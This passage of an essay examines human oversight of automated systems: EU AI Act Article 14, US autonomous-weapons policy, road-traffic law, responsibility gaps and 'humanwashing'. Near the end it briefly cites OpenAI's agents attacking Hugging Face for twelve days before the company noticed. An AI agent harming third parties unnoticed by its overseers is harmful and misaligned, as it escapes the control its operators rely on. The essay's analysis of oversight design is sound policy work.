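Article 14 does not specify how quickly overseers must be able to do any of this. Developers must enable them to do it only "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

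Legislators wrote a stricter rule for AI that identifies people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd. The organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The need for a separate rule suggests that the general duty does not require people to approve every result.

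The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Courts will therefore not decide for some time how much the word "proportionate" allows.

### Two systems under the same rule

Suppose that one company uses AI to reject job applicants and another uses it to disconnect power lines. Both uses fall under Annex III.

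| Overseers must be able to… | Job applications | Power lines |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Recruiters learn which applicants it tends to misjudge | Engineers learn which grid conditions its developers tested |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Recruiters question low scores | Engineers question the recommended settings |
| Interpret the output | Recruiters see the reasons for a score | Engineers see the readings behind a disconnection |
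| Override or reverse the output | Before a rejection goes out | Only after a disconnection, by reconnecting the line |
| Stop the system safely | Applicants wait | Ordinary relays take over |

Recruiters can receive more applications than they have time to read. If 2,000 arrive each week and two recruiters each have 30 hours to review them, they have 1.8 minutes per application. If a proper reading takes six minutes, they would need 200 hours, or about seven recruiters. Article 14 gives overseers the power to reverse any rejection but does not expressly require them to read every application. Still, that power is of little use if nobody opens the files. Proportionality seems unlikely to excuse a shortage of time that the company could end by hiring five more recruiters, or by checking a sample and letting rejected applicants ask for a review.

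People react too slowly to supervise the program that protects the power lines, and hiring more of them would not help. Under Article 14, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Making the program wait for a person would increase those risks, because a short circuit would keep damaging equipment in the meantime. Article 14 is therefore best read as requiring that engineers can set the program's limits, notice when grid conditions go beyond what its developers tested, and switch to a fallback. The requirement of a safe state then matters more than the stop button, because a button that left the lines with no protection would not meet it.

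The same phrase, "appropriate and proportionate", should therefore be read strictly for the recruiters and more leniently on timing for the engineers. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching the Act's requirements, including human oversight, to the severity and uncertainty of the risks. By that standard, the grid program would need stricter testing and tighter limits, because people can do so little once it acts.

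The Act tells organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and it provides for fines. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, is therefore partly unfair to complain that nobody says exactly who the overseer is or how to enforce the duty. But the Act does not say how many decisions one person may handle. A Malaysian proposal described in the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) would likewise require reviewers to have the authority and competence to overrule the machine. A recruiter with 1.8 minutes for each application might have both and still lack the time to use them.

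### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The human judgement can come before an autonomous weapon fires, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use it. The directive allows the armed forces to develop such weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a paper for international talks in 2018, the US government explained that no single level of judgement suits every situation and that judgement does not require manual control.

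The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop the attack or prompt the operator for further instructions. For example, a commander might activate a weapon for 30 minutes over a small stretch of sea. These limits resemble an action envelope, except that nobody can reverse a strike.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces put them into use. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too urgent or numerous to handle otherwise, if an operator supervises the weapons and they select only objects as targets. Aegis and Patriot, used against missiles, seem to fit this description. Exempt weapons still need testing and ordinary approval, but the directive waives the senior review for some of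 the weapons that leave people the least time to react.

There is a case for the exemption, since navies have long experience of such defences and an incoming missile may leave no alternative. But operators are supposed to be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and the directive does not say how they could do so within a few seconds. The exemption also depends on what a weapon is *intended* to hit, which may differ from what it does hit, as when Patriot killed the crew of the Tornado because it had classified their aircraft as a missile.

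Weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected do not need the senior review either. Software may find, identify and rank the targets, and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision. An operator who approves 200 targets at 20 seconds each will finish in just over an hour and will formally have selected every one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Defense Department should treat such targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

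### What changed in 2026

According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered the Defense Department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement. The 90 days ended in early September, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date.

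The department had also revised its guidance on choosing targets. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the guidance approved in April envisages moving from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them while people monitor it. People would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The guidance also says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

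The department, however, has publicly said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If that phrase means that a person approves each attack, the 2023 text contains no such rule.

People who make their decisions before a weapon acts need to find out afterwards how well those decisions worked. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of ten military AI projects, which included weapons and other tools. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. That is worrying, although the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

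### The international talks

In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva after more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons. Experts had settled on the elements of a possible agreement but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

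NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and the members decide by consensus. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the members settled on "develop".

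The expert group now has two years to draft an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued before the meeting, Human Rights Watch and two other groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules.

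The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. A ship's defence against missiles targets objects, so neither proposal would obviously ban it. But if meaningful control required a person to be able to stop each shot, the coalition's proposal could rule out most missile defence. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, limits that a commander sets in advance could be enough.

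International humanitarian law applies regardless of what the talks produce. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander can consider all this before activating a weapon, but a road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by one o'clock. The commander's judgement becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the wider the area it covers.

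### Drivers who must control their cars at all times

Road traffic law once came much closer to requiring control in the moment. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, agreed in Vienna, binds most European countries but not the United States. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Article 13 also requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

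Automatic emergency braking was hard to reconcile with this wording, because the driver may have no time to prevent the braking. The ability to override a system is convincing as a form of control for cruise control, which a driver has time to correct. It is less convincing for emergency braking, even if pressing the accelerator cancels the braking, because the stop is nearly over before the driver understands what is happening.

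Under an amendment that took effect in March 2016, a system that influences how a vehicle is driven is compatible with the driver's duties if it meets the international technical rules for vehicles, *or* if the driver can override it or switch it off. A brake that meets the technical rules therefore complies even if nobody could override it in time. A switch that the driver uses before setting off would satisfy the second condition. In effect, much of the task of controlling the car has passed to the engineers and regulators who decide how the brake must perform.

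Another amendment to the Convention, in force since July 2022, covers cars that drive themselves. The Convention still requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but the amendment treats this requirement as satisfied while an automated driving system is in use, provided that the system complies with national technical rules and national law. This applies only in the country whose law allows the system. The amendment relies on a legal fiction, but it does not depend on someone in the car being able to react in time, and regulators can test whether a system meets the technical rules.

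### Who is responsible?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The officer in charge when Patriot shot down the F-18 may be an example, if Hawley is right that the inquiry judged the officer with hindsight.

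A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, is less clear-cut. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving and relied on the operator to intervene, but had not designed the system to alert her. She had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge the company. Accident investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, so some of the blame was fair. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching reliable automation.

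The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described the opposite danger in 2004, that nobody would be responsible, and called it a responsibility gap. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The makers of a machine that keeps learning can't foresee everything it will do, and its operators can't control it closely enough to prevent mistakes. It makes no sense to blame the machine, so nobody can fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

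Matthias looks for someone who controlled the particular act. But people also answer for risks they knowingly create. A company that sells an unpredictable machine has chosen to sell it, and a manager who lets it act without approval has chosen that too. In the example of the power lines, several people could have prevented a wrong disconnection well before it happened:

| Who | What they could have done | When |
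|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the program in more conditions | Before selling it |
| Electricity company | Choose a different program or a safer fallback | Before installing it |
| Engineer who set the limits | Allow for heavy loads | Months or days before |
| Operator on duty | Reconnect the line | Only afterwards |

In 2007 a court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company of negligent homicide over the Überlingen mid-air collision. They were responsible for the conditions in which a controller worked alone that night, although they had not directed the aircraft.

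Legislators can also decide in advance who is responsible. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and a company has to answer for it. The immunity ends if the person ignores a request to take over, so the rule is fair only if the request allows enough time to respond. The Act takes the option that Billings's argument left open, which is to remove the driver's responsibility rather than give them authority over something too fast to control.

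Responsibility can remain unclear when harm comes from many small decisions. In the Iberian blackout, hundreds of owners might each have chosen a reasonable setting for their own plant. A law can still make someone pay compensation, sometimes without proof of fault, but it is much harder to say who is to blame unless somebody had the job of checking how the settings would work together.

### Humanwashing

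Companies may keep a person in the process because it looks good. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without specifying what the human sees, when they can intervene or whether intervening changes anything.

They also object to the word "loop". With a remotely controlled robot, information flows from the sensors to a person and instructions flow back, which forms a loop. A clerk who reviews a loan decision is not normally part of one. The objection is correct, but replacing the phrase would not solve much, since a company could make the same empty claim in other words.

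Companies can benefit legally from claiming that a person is involved in a decision. European data protection law gives people special rights over decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a company may hope to avoid the corresponding duties by adding a person to the process. Data protection authorities have said that token involvement does not count, but a rejected job applicant cannot see how long the recruiter spent on the application.

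Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together performed significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did particularly badly at making decisions and when the AI was better than the people. This suggests that adding a human reviewer does not necessarily improve a good system. The review does not show that people do worse with AI than without it, because it compared the combination with whichever was better alone.

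Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, wrote in 2022 that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". The evidence on failed vetoes supports part of this claim. If a government office buys an unreliable program because a clerk will check its output, and the clerk catches few of its mistakes, the promise of oversight has made things worse. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly questions the American assumption that human review of government AI preserves accountability.

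### The case for keeping the duty

Abolishing the duty of human oversight would remove a reason to build the controls people need, without making the systems more reliable. A provider that must supply a stop procedure has to work out what a safe state is, and one that must let people interpret the output has to record how the system reached it. These features are hard to add after a customer has installed the system.

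Human oversight is also useful when nobody can prevent the first mistake. Knight Capital's software traded for 45 minutes, and OpenAI's agents had been attacking Hugging Face for twelve days when the company found out. A person with clear authority to stop either system could have prevented much of the harm. Financial rules on kill functions follow similar reasoning, since it is worth cancelling a firm's remaining orders even after some have gone through. An applicant wrongly rejected by a program needs someone with the power to reverse the decision.

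The duty makes more sense if oversight covers more than approving each action. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that AI agents need more than a human in the loop. They discuss monitoring agents in real time, steering them and auditing them afterwards, and they make recommendations to the organisations that build and use agents. The electricity company could meet a duty of this kind even though an engineer cannot react in a tenth of a second.

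Regulators could make humanwashing harder by asking organisations to say what each overseer is meant to do and to prove that the oversight works. If the company with 2,000 job applicants claims that its recruiters correct the program's mistakes, it could test this by adding 50 strong applications with wrongly low scores. If the recruiters corrected only five, the company would have to give them more time, improve the program or stop making the claim. The electricity company would instead claim that its engineers chose sound limits and can switch to a working fallback, and a regulator could test that by having them make the switch.
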